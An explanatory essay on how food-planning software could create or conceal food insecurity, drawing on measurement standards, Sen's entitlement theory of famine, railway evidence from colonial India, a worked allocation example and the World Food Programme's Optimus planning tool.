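# Can Algorithmic Logistics Optimization Create or Conceal Food Insecurity?

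## What food insecurity is and what food-planning software does

Food insecurity is limited or uncertain access to enough food for a healthy life. The term covers both a family that runs short of grocery money in the last week of the month and a district where people are starving. People can be food insecure even where shops are full. Grocery chains, wholesalers and aid agencies use food-planning software to estimate how much food people will buy or need, order it, decide where to send it and, in shops, set its price. Whether such planning can cause or conceal food insecurity depends on what counts as food insecurity and on what the programs compute.

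### Defining and measuring food insecurity

Researchers usually divide food security into four parts. Availability means that food is physically present in an area, whether from farms, stocks, imports or aid. Access means that a household can get that food, which in most places means buying it. Use, often called "utilization" in the literature, means that people can turn food into nourishment, which requires clean water, cooking fuel and a body healthy enough to absorb it. Stability means that the other three hold over time, even through a lost job or a closed road. Availability does not guarantee access, because people can go hungry near food they have no entitlement to, meaning no legal way to get it by growing, earning, trading or receiving support.

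The standard measure of food insecurity in the United States is a household questionnaire from the Department of Agriculture (USDA). It has 18 questions in three stages, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Security in the U.S.* Most households answer only the first three, or five if they have children, because those that report no trouble by then skip the rest. The questions vary in severity, and the examples in AEI's *Economic Characteristics of the Food Insecure* (2024) range from the statement "We couldn't afford to eat balanced meals" to a question about adults not eating for a whole day. The answers place each household in one of four ranges, from high to very low food security, and households in the lower two count as food insecure.

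*Defining and Measuring Food Security*, from the National Academies, explains that every question specifies a lack of money as the cause. Someone who skips lunch to lose weight therefore does not count as food insecure. Strictly, neither does someone who had the money but found the shelf empty, so the questionnaire detects shop shortages poorly. USDA also cautions that the questionnaire measures conditions that may lead to hunger and does not establish how much hunger follows. In September 2025, the department announced that it was ending the annual survey that carried these questions, according to FRAC's *Federal Food Security Data Collection*.

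*The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, a yearly report by five United Nations agencies, estimates that 645 million people, or 7.8% of humanity, faced chronic hunger in 2025, with a range of 608 to 696 million (summarized in Knowledge4Policy, 2026). By a broader measure in the same report, 25.8% of people were moderately or severely food insecure (cited in IISD, 2026). The rate of chronic hunger is below 2.5% in Northern America and Europe, so in the countries where grocery software is most common, food insecurity mostly means having too little money for an adequate diet and seldom means starvation.

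Acute food insecurity is deprivation severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods now. Aid agencies grade it on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale that a partnership of governments and other organizations maintains. The table combines the household descriptions in FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* with the malnutrition ranges in USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022).

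| Phase | What a household at this phase faces | Acute malnutrition expected in an area at this phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Meets food and other essential needs without unusual measures | Under 5% |
| 2. Stressed | Eats just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–10% |
| 3. Crisis | Has gaps in its food, or closes them by using up assets it lives from | 10–15% |
| 4. Emergency | Has large gaps, or limits them only by emergency measures and selling off assets | 15–30% |
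| 5. Catastrophe (household) or Famine (area) | Lacks food to an extreme degree after trying everything | 30% or more |

Analysts classify an area as in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. That death rate would kill about 7% of the population in a year. The IPC's famine fact sheet (2025) distinguishes "solid evidence", where the data clearly show that all three thresholds have been met, from "reasonable evidence", where they clearly show two and analysts judge the third likely. An independent committee reviews each case. Governments and international agencies, rather than the IPC, announce the famine, and according to the fact sheet, many people will already have died by then.

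The scale assigns an area the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. A district where 15% of households are in catastrophe can therefore appear on the map in phase 4 or even phase 3. The World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reports that about 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, were in phase 3 or worse in May 2026. "Risk" in that title is a technical term meaning that famine is a realistic worst case, though not the most likely one.

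### One carton of milk through a grocery chain

People give a planning program an objective function and a set of constraints. The objective function is the quantity the program tries to maximize or minimize, such as profit or cost. A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. For a route planner, the objective might be to minimize the total cost of driving, and the constraints might be that no truck carries more than its capacity and that every store has its milk before opening. The program searches for the plan that best achieves the objective while meeting all the constraints. Anything not included in the objective or the constraints has no influence on the result.

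Planning starts with data from the till, where each scan records the product, store, time and price. The chain joins these records to its stock counts, delivery logs and calendar of promotions to produce a table of how many cartons of milk each store sold each day. Mistakes at this stage, before any optimization, carry through to every later one. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026), an account of planning tools at the food and drinks manufacturer, describes retail records with missing weeks, inconsistent promotion labels and prices that differed from those in the shops. Stock counts also become inaccurate through theft, misplaced goods and typing errors. Because the table records only sales, it understates demand on days when the milk ran out.

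Next, the software forecasts how many cartons each store will sell each day, using sales history, holidays, weather and planned discounts. The aim is to minimize error on sales the model has not yet seen. Older methods extrapolate from a product's own past sales, giving recent weeks more weight. Machine-learning models, often large sets of decision trees or neural networks, pool information across products and stores, so they can forecast sales of a new brand using the sales history of similar ones. Review studies find that these models are widely used in supply-chain forecasting, according to *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026).

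A replenishment program calculates how much to order from the forecast, the stock on hand, the cartons already on their way, the supplier's delivery time and minimum order, and the product's shelf life. For example, a store might expect to sell 120 cartons before it can next restock and want another 15 as safety stock in case the forecast is wrong or a truck is late. With 45 cartons on the shelf and 30 on the way, it would order 60. These programs are usually designed to minimize the combined cost of storage, spoilage and lost sales, or to maximize profit. Kaur and Prakash (2025), in *Adaptive Inventory Strategies using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Agri-Food Supply Chains*, train a program by trial and error to choose order quantities for fresh produce that maximize profit across the whole supply chain. They write that excess stock leads to holding and wastage costs, while shortages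 lead to lost customers.

Chains that order this way often practise just-in-time supply, with frequent small deliveries timed to expected sales and little stock held in between. For milk, this means fresher cartons, less waste and less money tied up in stock. Kaur and Prakash cite estimates that 13% of the world's food is lost between harvest and retail and that shops, caterers and households waste another 17%, so the possible savings are large. The drawback is that shops have less stock to fall back on when a truck fails to arrive. Walmart, the largest American grocer, told investors in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its inventory had grown 2.6%, about half as fast as its sales, and presented this as good management. The figure covers all its merchandise, including clothes and televisions, so it does not directly measure how much food Walmart holds.

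Allocation begins at the distribution center. The software uses confirmed deliveries and each store's stock and forecast to set a quantity per store, generally with the aim of keeping both empty shelves and waste low. The step is routine until supply falls short. If ten stores have ordered 1,000 cartons of milk between them and the dairy sends 800, a person or a rule has to determine which stores get less than they ordered. One rule is to cut every order by a fifth; another is to fill the busiest stores' orders first, which leaves different people without milk.

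Routing uses those quantities, the available trucks and drivers, and each store's delivery hours to plan each truck's sequence of stops. Researchers commonly optimize routes for cost, but seldom for cost alone. Kaur and Prakash review earlier studies, including one that ranks milk-delivery routes in Ireland by cost and carbon emissions and another that minimizes both cost and delivery time for a bread factory.

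The last step is setting the price. The PepsiCo system has the usual two-part design, in which a machine-learning model predicts how much of a product will sell at each of many discount levels and an optimizer uses those predictions to plan prices and promotions. A grocer can use the same method for a carton of milk two days from its date, to find the markdown that recovers the most money before the milk spoils. Not every chain wants to change prices often. Walmart's stated policy is to keep prices low and steady, without frequent promotions.

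Aid agencies plan a similar supply chain but have no sales data, so they must estimate need from surveys, market prices and other indirect signs. *AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes early-warning systems that draw on sources from local news reports to satellite images of crops. It also lists unequal access to information and misuse by hostile actors among the risks.

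### How much AI does, and what people still decide

Business surveys suggest that food distribution is behind the rest of the economy in adopting AI. In early May 2026, around 14% of American retail businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Wholesalers are also adopting it more slowly than average, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

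These percentages probably understate how much food passes through such systems, because they count a corner shop and a national chain as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms across all industries use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. However, these statistics count a retailer that uses AI only to write advertisements, and may leave out one that orders stock using a thirty-year-old formula.

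Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) mentions AI-powered tools for customers, staff and operations but doesn't specify which orders or routes they determine. It lists poor demand forecasts as a risk because they could leave the company with too much or too little stock. Most of the goods for its American and foreign shops pass through its own distribution facilities, 192 of which are in the United States. Walmart's finance chief told investors that about 60% of its American stores receive some freight from automated centers, CIO Dive reported. Machines move the pallets in these centers, but the figure doesn't show whether people or software chose the quantities. *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* (Wells, 2026) reports that a recent AI tool at Albertsons, another large American grocer, helps warehouse workers check whether pallets of strawberries meet the company's standard.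 The experts in that article treat operations run by AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little step-by-step instruction, as something to prepare for.

*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with a large supermarket chain, gives the most detailed description of who does what. It reports that most AI in retail does a single job, such as predicting demand, setting prices or recommending products, and that people do the work in between. Category managers pull sales figures into spreadsheets every week or month. Buyers calculate order quantities, email suppliers and chase the ones who do not reply. Coordinators at the distribution center divide the stock among stores by hand and may run out of time to revise the plan before the trucks leave. The paper proposes a replacement for this labor, so its authors have some reason to emphasize it. Chains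 with automatic ordering will look different, but the description shows that a single program does not always run everything.

Their replacement consists of six AI agents that handle forecasting, stock monitoring, purchasing, supplier contact, allocation with truck scheduling, and exceptions such as late deliveries. A manager must approve each purchase order and dispatch plan before it takes effect. Bandara and colleagues report that the trial reduced manual coordination and matched supply to demand better across stores. The system is still a proof of concept, as is the forecasting and reordering prototype in *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment* (2025). It is hard to know in advance how much control the approval step gives managers. A chain with hundreds of stores produces more order lines than anyone can check one by one, so that control depends heavily on which lines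 the system flags.

### Creating and concealing, by accident or on purpose

Planning creates food insecurity when it leaves fewer people able to get enough food than there would otherwise be. The comparison is difficult because the effect of a stockout, such as an empty milk shelf, depends on where it happens. If the shop across the road has milk at the same price, access barely changes. In a town with one shop and no bus, the same stockout can leave people without milk. A fair test also has to compare the results with those of the older method, since buyers who plan with spreadsheets run out of milk too.

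Planning conceals food insecurity when it makes existing hunger or shortages harder to see, even if nobody's meals change at first. For example, if a store runs out of milk by noon every Friday and the chain's table shows only low Friday sales, a manager may conclude that few people there want milk on Fridays. This can then create food insecurity if the next order is smaller or an aid agency sends its trucks elsewhere.

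Food-planning software can create or conceal food insecurity by accident or on purpose, depending on what the people using it knew and wanted. A forecasting error that empties a shelf is an accident. An official acts deliberately if he removes a district from a delivery plan to starve it, or publishes a reassuring estimate in place of a survey he expects to show bad results. An intermediate case, probably more common than these two deliberate ones, is a planner who sees that the cheapest plan drops a remote town and approves it anyway, though he does not want anyone there to go hungry.

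## Hunger where food is available: famine economics from Sen onward

For a long time, the usual explanation of famine was that a drought, flood or war had left too little food. The Indian economist Amartya Sen called this the "food availability decline" view and argued that it could not account for several of the worst famines of the twentieth century. He set out an alternative in the article *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981) and tested it against case studies in the book *Poverty and Famines* (1981). In his account, starvation means that particular people cannot get enough food. A national shortage is one possible cause, and investigators have to establish whether it is the actual one.

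### How a wage can fail to buy food

Sen begins with a person's endowment, which is everything the person owns, including the ability to work. The person's exchange entitlement is the range of goods he or she could legally obtain with that endowment. If that range doesn't include enough food, the person will starve without charity. Sen explains that this can happen when people lose part of their endowment, as when a herder's cattle die, or when the same endowment buys less.

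For people who live by selling one thing, the most food they can get is

F = q × p ÷ p_f

where q is the amount they sell, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. For a laborer, q is days of work and p is the daily wage. Suppose a laborer works 24 days a month at 10 rupees a day, and grain costs 4 rupees a kilogram. A month's pay buys 60 kg, and the family needs 45. If grain then rises to 8 rupees and the wage only to 11, the same month's work buys 33 kg. If a flood also cuts the work to 16 days, it buys 22 kg, less than half of what the family needs.

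This can happen without a smaller harvest. If the government starts building an airfield nearby and pays its workers well, they buy more grain than before. The amount for sale has not changed, so the price rises until other people, mostly those whose pay has not gone up, buy less.

Farmers who eat what they grow, by contrast, are not harmed by a higher grain price, but they lose their food directly when a crop fails, whatever happens in the market. Sen calls this a direct entitlement failure and the laborer's case a trade entitlement failure. One testable implication is that when food prices surge, sharecroppers, who keep part of their crop, should do better than laborers paid in money, even if the two groups are normally about equally poor.

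### Bengal, Wollo and Bangladesh

Sen's main evidence comes from three famines. The table gives his figures.

| | Bengal, 1943 | Wollo (Ethiopia), 1973 | Bangladesh, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food supply | Rice about 5% below the average of the previous five years; grain per head about 9% above 1941, when there was no famine | Harvest failed in Wollo; national output down by 7% at most | Grain per head at its highest for 1971–75 |
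| Grain price | From 13–14 rupees per maund (37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943 | No major grain more than 10% above its 1970–72 average | Rice up 78% from July to October |
| Purchasing power | A day's farm wage in the town of Bolpur bought 76% less rice in May 1943 than in December 1941 | No wage figures; farmers lost their income along with their crop | A rural day's wage bought 45% less rice in October than a year earlier |

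The official inquiry into the Bengal famine estimated about 1.5 million deaths and blamed a serious shortage of rice. Using the inquiry's own method, Sen estimates about three million. A cyclone, floods and a fungus had damaged the main winter crop of 1942, and Japan's capture of Burma had ended imports from there. Sen argues that these losses were too small to explain the disaster and that wartime spending did much of the harm. The government was paying for military construction largely by printing money, which raised prices and the incomes of people with war work. In Calcutta, the government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. Farm laborers had neither war work nor guaranteed food. In Bolpur, their pay rose by 35% between December 1941 and May 1943, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold.

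As people spent more on rice, they spent less on haircuts, fish and milk, so workers in those trades also suffered. By the summer of 1943, a barber in Bolpur could buy less than a fifth as much rice with the price of a haircut as in late 1941. In a survey of 386 villages, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm laborers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasant and sharecropper families. Sen's theory predicts this ordering.

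In Wollo, the harvest failed after the main rains of 1972 and then the spring rains of 1973 failed. Estimates of famine deaths in Ethiopia between 1972 and 1974 range from 50,000 to 200,000. Sen tries to explain why food did not arrive from the rest of the country. Using a government survey that graded each district's harvest, he estimates that national output was only about 7% below normal, even assuming that the districts with the worst grade grew nothing. Many people blamed the roads, but the main north–south highway ran through the area with the most hunger, and crowds stopped cars and buses on it to ask for food.

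The prices are the stronger evidence. If people with money had been bidding for grain that trucks could not deliver, its price would have risen. In Dessie, Wollo's main grain market, the price barely moved. The farmers needed food but had lost the income to buy it, so they added little to effective demand (the amount people want and can pay for), and their hunger did not show in the grain price.

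Herders in Harerghe province, further south, suffered both kinds of loss the following year. They normally sold animals to buy grain and got about half their calories from crops, because calories from animals cost about twice as much as calories from grain. During the drought many animals died, and herders could get less grain for each one that survived. Sen estimates that the two losses together reduced the amount of grain herders could get for an average herd by 84% in southern Ogaden and by 92% in the Issa Desert. In Ogaden, the fall in the value of each animal contributed more to this reduction than the animal deaths did.

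The Bangladesh floods of 1974 came between June and September, when farm laborers usually find the most work. The floods cut farm work immediately, while most of the rice they destroyed was not due for harvest until November. Rice output rose from the year before in all three districts that researchers at the time classed as famine districts, by 22% in Mymensingh, 17% in Rangpur and 10% in Sylhet. In Mymensingh, the daily wage fell by 31% between June and October while the price of rice more than doubled, so a day's work bought 70% less rice. The government put the death toll at 26,000, but Sen cites an estimate of about a million deaths by January 1975.

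The finding that 1974 was a good year for food depends on which winter crop counts toward that year. Sen counts the one harvested around the start of 1974, and he acknowledges in a footnote that counting the one harvested at the end would turn the year from a peak into a trough. His choice is right for estimating what people could have eaten during the famine. But traders in September could see that the next crop had been damaged, and they acted on it.

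### Hoarding and mistaken forecasts

Holding back grain is often useful. A trader who expects rice to be scarcer in three months stores it to sell at a higher price. If the forecast is correct, people have more to eat when they need it most, but if it is wrong, the trader has taken rice off the market at the worst time.

In Bangladesh, the price of rice rose by 78% between July and October 1974, then fell so fast that someone who bought at the average October price and sold in December lost a quarter of the money. In *The Performance of Rice Markets in Bangladesh during the 1974 Famine* (1985), the economist Martin Ravallion found that people had overestimated how much the floods would harm the coming harvest. They held on to their rice, and the price rose well above what the harvest later justified. In a later book, *Markets and Famines*, he presents a theory of how deaths can climb steeply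 with no fall in the total food supply. A person's chance of survival drops quickly once consumption goes below a minimum, so taking rice from the poor, or from the hungriest month, causes more deaths than the same rice would prevent elsewhere.

Price bubbles may form even when traders make no mistakes. *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (2000) uses a model in which traders make the best use of the information they have, yet the price of a storable food can still rise uncontrollably because each trader's expectation of a higher price helps to raise it.

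Hoarding was also only a partial explanation, since rice prices had risen by between 7% and 19% in each of the first four months of 1974, before the floods. *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) traces the trouble to 1972, when inflation rose sharply and wages only partly kept up. By the time the price jumped, many rural families had little left to fall back on.

A government with large food stocks can make hoarding unprofitable by selling from them. Bangladesh had small stocks and was short of dollars. In September 1974, according to Sen, the United States threatened to cut off food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute to Cuba. Grain imports that September and October were less than a fifth of what they had been a year earlier. Public kitchens fed 4.35 million people at one stage, but the rations were small.

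Sen describes similar behavior in Bengal. After the disappointing winter harvest of 1942, farmers and traders kept back much more rice than usual, which turned a moderate production shortfall into a severe market shortage. Prices had more than doubled in a year and borrowing cost around 7%, so anyone who expected prices to keep rising had good reason to delay selling.

### Disputes over Sen's account

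The most hostile critic of the Bengal study is the agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick. In *The causes of famine* (1986), he accuses Sen of relying on bad statistics and misquoting his sources. His main argument, which he makes at greater length in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines* (1986), is that if millions starved in a province with enough rice, other people must have eaten what the starving did not. Bowbrick calculates that no group could have eaten that much extra, and concludes that the province was short of rice.

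Other scholars also give physical causes more weight than Sen does. *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2012) summarizes the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda's point that the military had taken over much of Bengal's railway capacity, which weakened the links between its markets. The summary also mentions the loss of Burmese rice and two studies that attribute the poor harvest to a rare outbreak of brown spot, a rice disease.

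Sen's figures already include the lost imports and the officially estimated crop damage, so the dispute is mostly about whether those estimates were reliable. The official inquiry assumed that stocks from earlier years had run down by 1943. One of its members objected that nobody had any data on rice stocks, and nobody has since found data that would settle the matter. However, Bowbrick's arithmetic is less decisive than it looks, because Bengal had about 60 million people and a 5% shortfall equals the entire diet of three million. If that loss fell wholly on the poorest, many of them would die even if nobody else ate more than usual.

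The pattern of victims does not settle the argument either, because a real shortage would also have raised the price of rice and hurt people who bought their food before it hurt those who grew it. The village survey is therefore good evidence that purchasing power determined who starved, but much weaker evidence about why rice became so expensive.

The disagreement has practical consequences, and both men use the Bengal government as a warning. Sen writes that officials had a fairly accurate idea of the total food supply and were wrongly reassured by it. In January 1943 the Viceroy, head of the British administration in India, told Bengal's premier that he must find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". Bowbrick's *The Bengal Famine* describes officials who thought the shortage was mainly psychological, blamed speculators and concentrated on bringing down the price in Calcutta.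 Bowbrick fears that a government that learned from Sen to expect enough food would repeat their mistake and fail to import any. Sen does not support that policy in his book. He writes that ending a famine takes a large public stock of food, whatever its cause, and he criticizes London for refusing the ships to bring more grain to India.

Sen also presents entitlement as a framework for studying famines, which can accommodate a crop failure as easily as a fall in wages. This flexibility protects it from some of Bowbrick's criticism but makes it hard to refute. Evidence can test the narrower claim that severe famines sometimes happen without much decline in supply. Bangladesh supports that claim better than Bengal does, because the evidence on supply is stronger. Ravallion concludes in *Famines and Economics* that Sen's lasting contribution was to show that famines can have several causes,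 including falling supply.

Other critics focus on what the framework leaves out. Stephen Devereux, who works on food security policy, objects that it treats people as separate owners and traders, although families and communities also influence who eats, and that it gives too little attention to politics. Alex de Waal studied the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, western Sudan, and found that many people chose to go hungry to keep the animals and seed they would need afterwards. He also found that disease was a more direct cause of death than starvation. He has also written about wars in which armed groups steal food or block its delivery, so that people may not get food even when they are fully entitled to it.

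Sen concedes several of these points. His book excludes looting from the analysis, such as in Szechwan in 1925, where retreating troops carried off the grain and the troops who replaced them took what was left. It also separates starvation from the epidemics that cause many famine deaths. He responds that most famines of his time took place under law and order, and that people in Bengal died in front of full food shops guarded by the state. That is a reasonable answer for Bengal, but it does not address sieges or other deliberate starvation. In his later work, Sen gives politics a larger role, arguing that elections and a free press push governments to stop famines early.

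### When trade brings food in and when it takes food away

In the 1840s, Ireland exported large quantities of food to England while its own people starved. Sen found the same thing on a smaller scale in Wollo, where grain left for Addis Ababa and Asmara. Markets respond to what people can pay, so food tends to leave a region whose people have lost their incomes, and Sen did not regard this as a malfunction.

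For example, suppose grain sells for 10 rupees a kilogram in a city, and moving it to or from a drought-stricken village costs 2. A trader gains by bringing grain in only if the villagers will pay more than 12. If the drought has ruined them and the village price drops below 8, the trader gains by buying there and selling in the city. Between 8 and 12, no grain moves. If a railway then cuts the transport cost to half a rupee, villagers who still have money benefit because grain arrives once their price passes 10.5. Villagers without money are worse off because grain now leaves whenever the local price is below 9.5. These outflows raise the local price, which helps villagers selling grain but hurts those who need to buy it.

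Adam Smith argued that drought would rarely lead to famine if governments allowed free trade. Gandhi thought that railways had made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain and it went "to the dearest markets". Burgess and Donaldson (2010) test these views in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, using the spread of railways across colonial India when famines killed between 15 and 30 million people.

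They followed 125 districts under direct British rule from 1875 to 1919. For each district and year, they recorded the rainfall, whether a railway line had reached the district, and a famine score from 0 (no mention of scarcity) to 3 (severe famine), based on a historian's reading of official reports. Their statistical model compares each district with itself before and after the railway came, and allows for anything that affected all of India in a given year. Before the railway, half a meter less rain roughly tripled the odds of a worse famine score. Afterwards, the same shortfall raised the odds by only about a fifth, an effect too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The result hardly changed when they allowed for the possibility that poor rains were becoming less dangerous over time anyway.

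Because a famine score is a rough measure, Burgess and Donaldson (2012) examined crop prices, farm incomes and death rates from 1861 to 1930. Their price data covered 17 crops in 239 districts. Before a railway arrived, an extra meter of rain on a crop lowered its local price by about 35%. Afterwards it lowered the price by only about 1%, so local weather had almost stopped affecting local prices. Farm income in money terms became more sensitive to rainfall, because a farmer with a bad harvest could no longer count on a high price for what was left. But real income, which adjusts for the cost of food, became less sensitive. Death rates varied closely with rainfall before the railways but hardly at all afterwards.

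This is good evidence that railways saved lives in India, though it does not fully answer Gandhi or Sen. The income measure is farm output per unit of land, which reflects landholders' returns better than what a laborer could buy. The death rates are more informative because they cover everyone, but the village headmen and watchmen who kept the registers missed many deaths, and the undercount was probably worst during famines. The government also did not choose routes at random, although Burgess and Donaldson argue that its motives were largely military and had little to do with a district's prospects.

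It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from trade. In an earlier draft, Burgess and Donaldson mention that railways could also have helped by moving workers, capital and famine relief. Relief may have mattered a good deal, because from 1883 India's Famine Code required officials to organize public works and other aid once they had declared a famine. Wages from those works would have given hungry people money to buy grain, and trains would have made the grain easier to deliver. Public money for irrigation might have done more to prevent crop failure. The Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads* puts spending by 1902 at £226 million on railways and £24 million on irrigation.

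Better transport can relieve a hungry district only if another district has food to spare, the hungry have savings, wages or relief money to buy it, and traders are free to move it. Bengal in late 1942 had at least some of this buying power, because war workers and the protected population of Calcutta were driving up the price of rice. Winter rice cost 14 rupees per maund in Bengal and about 6 in neighboring Orissa, but little of the cheaper rice could reach Bengal because the provinces had banned exports. Open trade would probably have reduced the famine, though buyers in Orissa would have paid more.

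In Wollo, grain cost about the same as in Addis Ababa even at the height of the famine, so traders had no reason to bring any in, and a better road would not have changed that. People in Wollo lacked income, so Dreze and Sen, in later work on preventing famine, recommend income support. Once people have money, traders have a motive to bring them food, though the state may have to sell some food itself to stop traders from colluding to keep the price high.

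A new transport link can also affect places it does not reach. Donaldson (2009), in *Railroads, economic development and famine prevention*, finds that the Indian railways raised real incomes overall but harmed neighboring regions that had no line.

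## How the planner's objective decides who gets food

Planning software that maximizes profit can send food away from hungry people, as the grain market did in Wollo. This can happen even with correct data and no bugs, because a profit objective gives no weight to people who cannot pay.

### A chain that supplies two towns

Suppose a grocery chain supplies towns A and B, and the people of each town need 100 tonnes of food a week. People in A can pay for all of it. People in B are poorer and can pay for only 40 tonnes. After the cost of buying and delivering the food, the chain has a margin of $0.40 per kilogram in A and $0.10 in B, or $400 and $100 per tonne. If x_A and x_B are the tonnes it ships to each town and S is its total supply, the planning problem is:

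maximize 400x_A + 100x_B

subject to x_A + x_B ≤ S, 0 ≤ x_A ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ x_B ≤ 40.

This is a linear program, because the objective and the constraints only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add them up. The limits of 100 and 40 are the towns' effective demand. B's need for 100 tonnes does not appear in the program, so it cannot affect the plan.

With 160 tonnes, the best plan ships 100 to A and 40 to B and leaves 20 in the warehouse. The chain can report a fill rate of 100%, because the fill rate is the share of orders or recorded demand met from stock, but B is 60 tonnes short of what its people need. Shipping the leftover 20 tonnes to B would have cut its shortfall to 40. No plan could have met both towns' needs in full, because together they need 200 tonnes and the chain had 160.

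If supply falls to 120 tonnes, A still gets 100 because each tonne earns four times as much there. The whole cut falls on B, which gets 20 tonnes, half of what its people could have paid for.

A manager can prevent this by adding the constraint x_B ≥ 40. The plan then ships 80 tonnes to A and 40 to B, and the weekly margin falls by $6,000, which is 20 tonnes times the $300 difference in margin. Most optimization software automatically calculates that $300 as the constraint's "shadow price", the change in the objective when the limit moves by one tonne. The chain can therefore look up how much margin it loses for each extra tonne it guarantees to the poorer town.

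| Supply and rule | Tonnes to A | Tonnes to B | Left over | Margin | Fill rate | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 tonnes, highest margin | 100 | 40 | 20 | $44,000 | 100% | 60 |
| 120 tonnes, highest margin | 100 | 20 | 0 | $42,000 | 86% | 80 |
| 120 tonnes, at least 40 to B | 80 | 40 | 0 | $36,000 | 86% | 80 |

The last two plans have the same fill rate and the same unmet need, so a manager who sees only the totals cannot tell that one of them halves B's deliveries. Replacing profit with total need in the objective is not enough, because a program that minimizes total unmet need scores a split of 100 and 20 the same as a split of 60 and 60. Someone still has to choose a rule for sharing the shortage, and if B is to get 60 tonnes, someone has to pay for the 20 that its people cannot afford.

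The example leaves out some things that would help B. A real chain might cut its price there to sell the leftover 20 tonnes, and a rival might open a shop.

### Planning food aid around need

Peters, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *The Nutritious Supply Chain*, describe Optimus, a tool with which the World Food Programme (WFP) plans its largest operations. Its objective is usually to minimize cost, which is not so different from a grocer's. Need enters through the constraints. If R_k is the number of grams of food k in each person's daily ration, v_kl is the amount of nutrient l in a gram of that food, and n_l is the daily requirement, then for every nutrient

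Σ_k v_kl × R_k ≥ n_l.

The amount of each food that a place must receive is the number of people there, times the number of days, times the daily ration per person, R_k. Ability to pay does not affect this amount. Because people of the same type get the same ration everywhere, a village at the end of a bad road gets as much per person as one beside the port. Peters and colleagues write that it would be unethical to feed only the people who are conveniently located.

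In 2015, WFP's office in Iraq, which often ran short of money, asked for a cheaper food parcel. The existing one supplied 1,844 kilocalories a day and cost $13.13 per person per month. After hundreds of trial runs, the office adopted a parcel with 1,841 kilocalories for $11.54, a 12% saving that came entirely from changing the contents rather than from better routes. Both parcels covered 69% of the nutrients people were missing. With 800,000 people receiving the parcel, the office saved $1.3 million a month, enough to absorb an equal funding cut or feed another 109,000 people.

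The choice of food also depends on which costs the planner counts. In Nigeria, WFP had been buying wheat for a third less than sorghum, but the two cost almost the same once transport and other expenses were included, and sorghum provided more nutrients for the money. A program that minimized only the purchase price would have chosen mostly wheat.

Optimus can calculate the cost of each option, but managers still have to make the difficult choice between them. In Yemen, the existing ration for four million people cost $55 million a month, and extending it to five million would have cost $70 million. WFP could instead feed five million people for the original $55 million with a smaller ration that met 80% of their energy requirement and scored 90% for nutrients overall. Peters and colleagues report that when money runs short, WFP usually prefers to give everyone a poorer ration than to give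 fewer people a full one.

The 90% score is a simple average across 11 nutrients, so a shortfall in vitamin C counts as much as a shortfall in energy, and a ration can score well while leaving people a fifth short of calories. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this problem and were working with WFP's nutritionists on a better measure. The model also treats costs, delivery times and capacities as known, which is a strong assumption in a war. It takes the number of recipients as given too, partly because treating both the ration and the number of people as unknowns would mean multiplying them together, and the program would no longer be linear. The plan therefore also leaves out anyone whom an official or eligibility software wrongly left off the list.

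People also have to be willing to eat the ration. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* gives the example of sorghum sent to people who do not know how to cook it. A later version of the model, in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026), uses a neural network to estimate how palatable each mix of 25 foods would be and requires the chosen mix to meet a minimum standard.

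The World Food Programme says it has used Optimus in 44 operations. In Haiti, the tool cut costs by $273,000 in 2023. In Bangladesh, an Optimus analysis showed that refugees' diets needed fortified cereals, and donors agreed to pay an extra $0.50 per person per month. A newer tool, SCOUT, plans where to buy and store food before it reaches the recipient country. The agency credits it with saving $6.2 million in two years and preventing a month-long break in nutrition aid for 270,000 people in 2023. *UN World Food Programme* reports that all of the agency's planning and analytics saved more than $150 million, enough to support two million people for a year. These figures come from the agency and its staff, but the Iraqi figure is detailed enough to be convincing because it compares two specific parcels for the same people.

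### How American food banks share out donations

Even a planner who aims to meet need can send food to the wrong place if they don't know what people already have. Feeding America supplies more than 200 American food banks, most of which are regional warehouses that stock local pantries and soup kitchens. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2015) describes the algorithm Feeding America used until 2005. Each food bank had a target weight of food based on the poverty and population of its area, and the one furthest below its target got the next offer. A refused load counted as if the food bank had accepted it.

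Food banks generally thought this need-based rule was fair. But it counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of frozen chicken. Feeding America also did not know what was on food banks' shelves, because they got about 80% of their food from other sources. At one point it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

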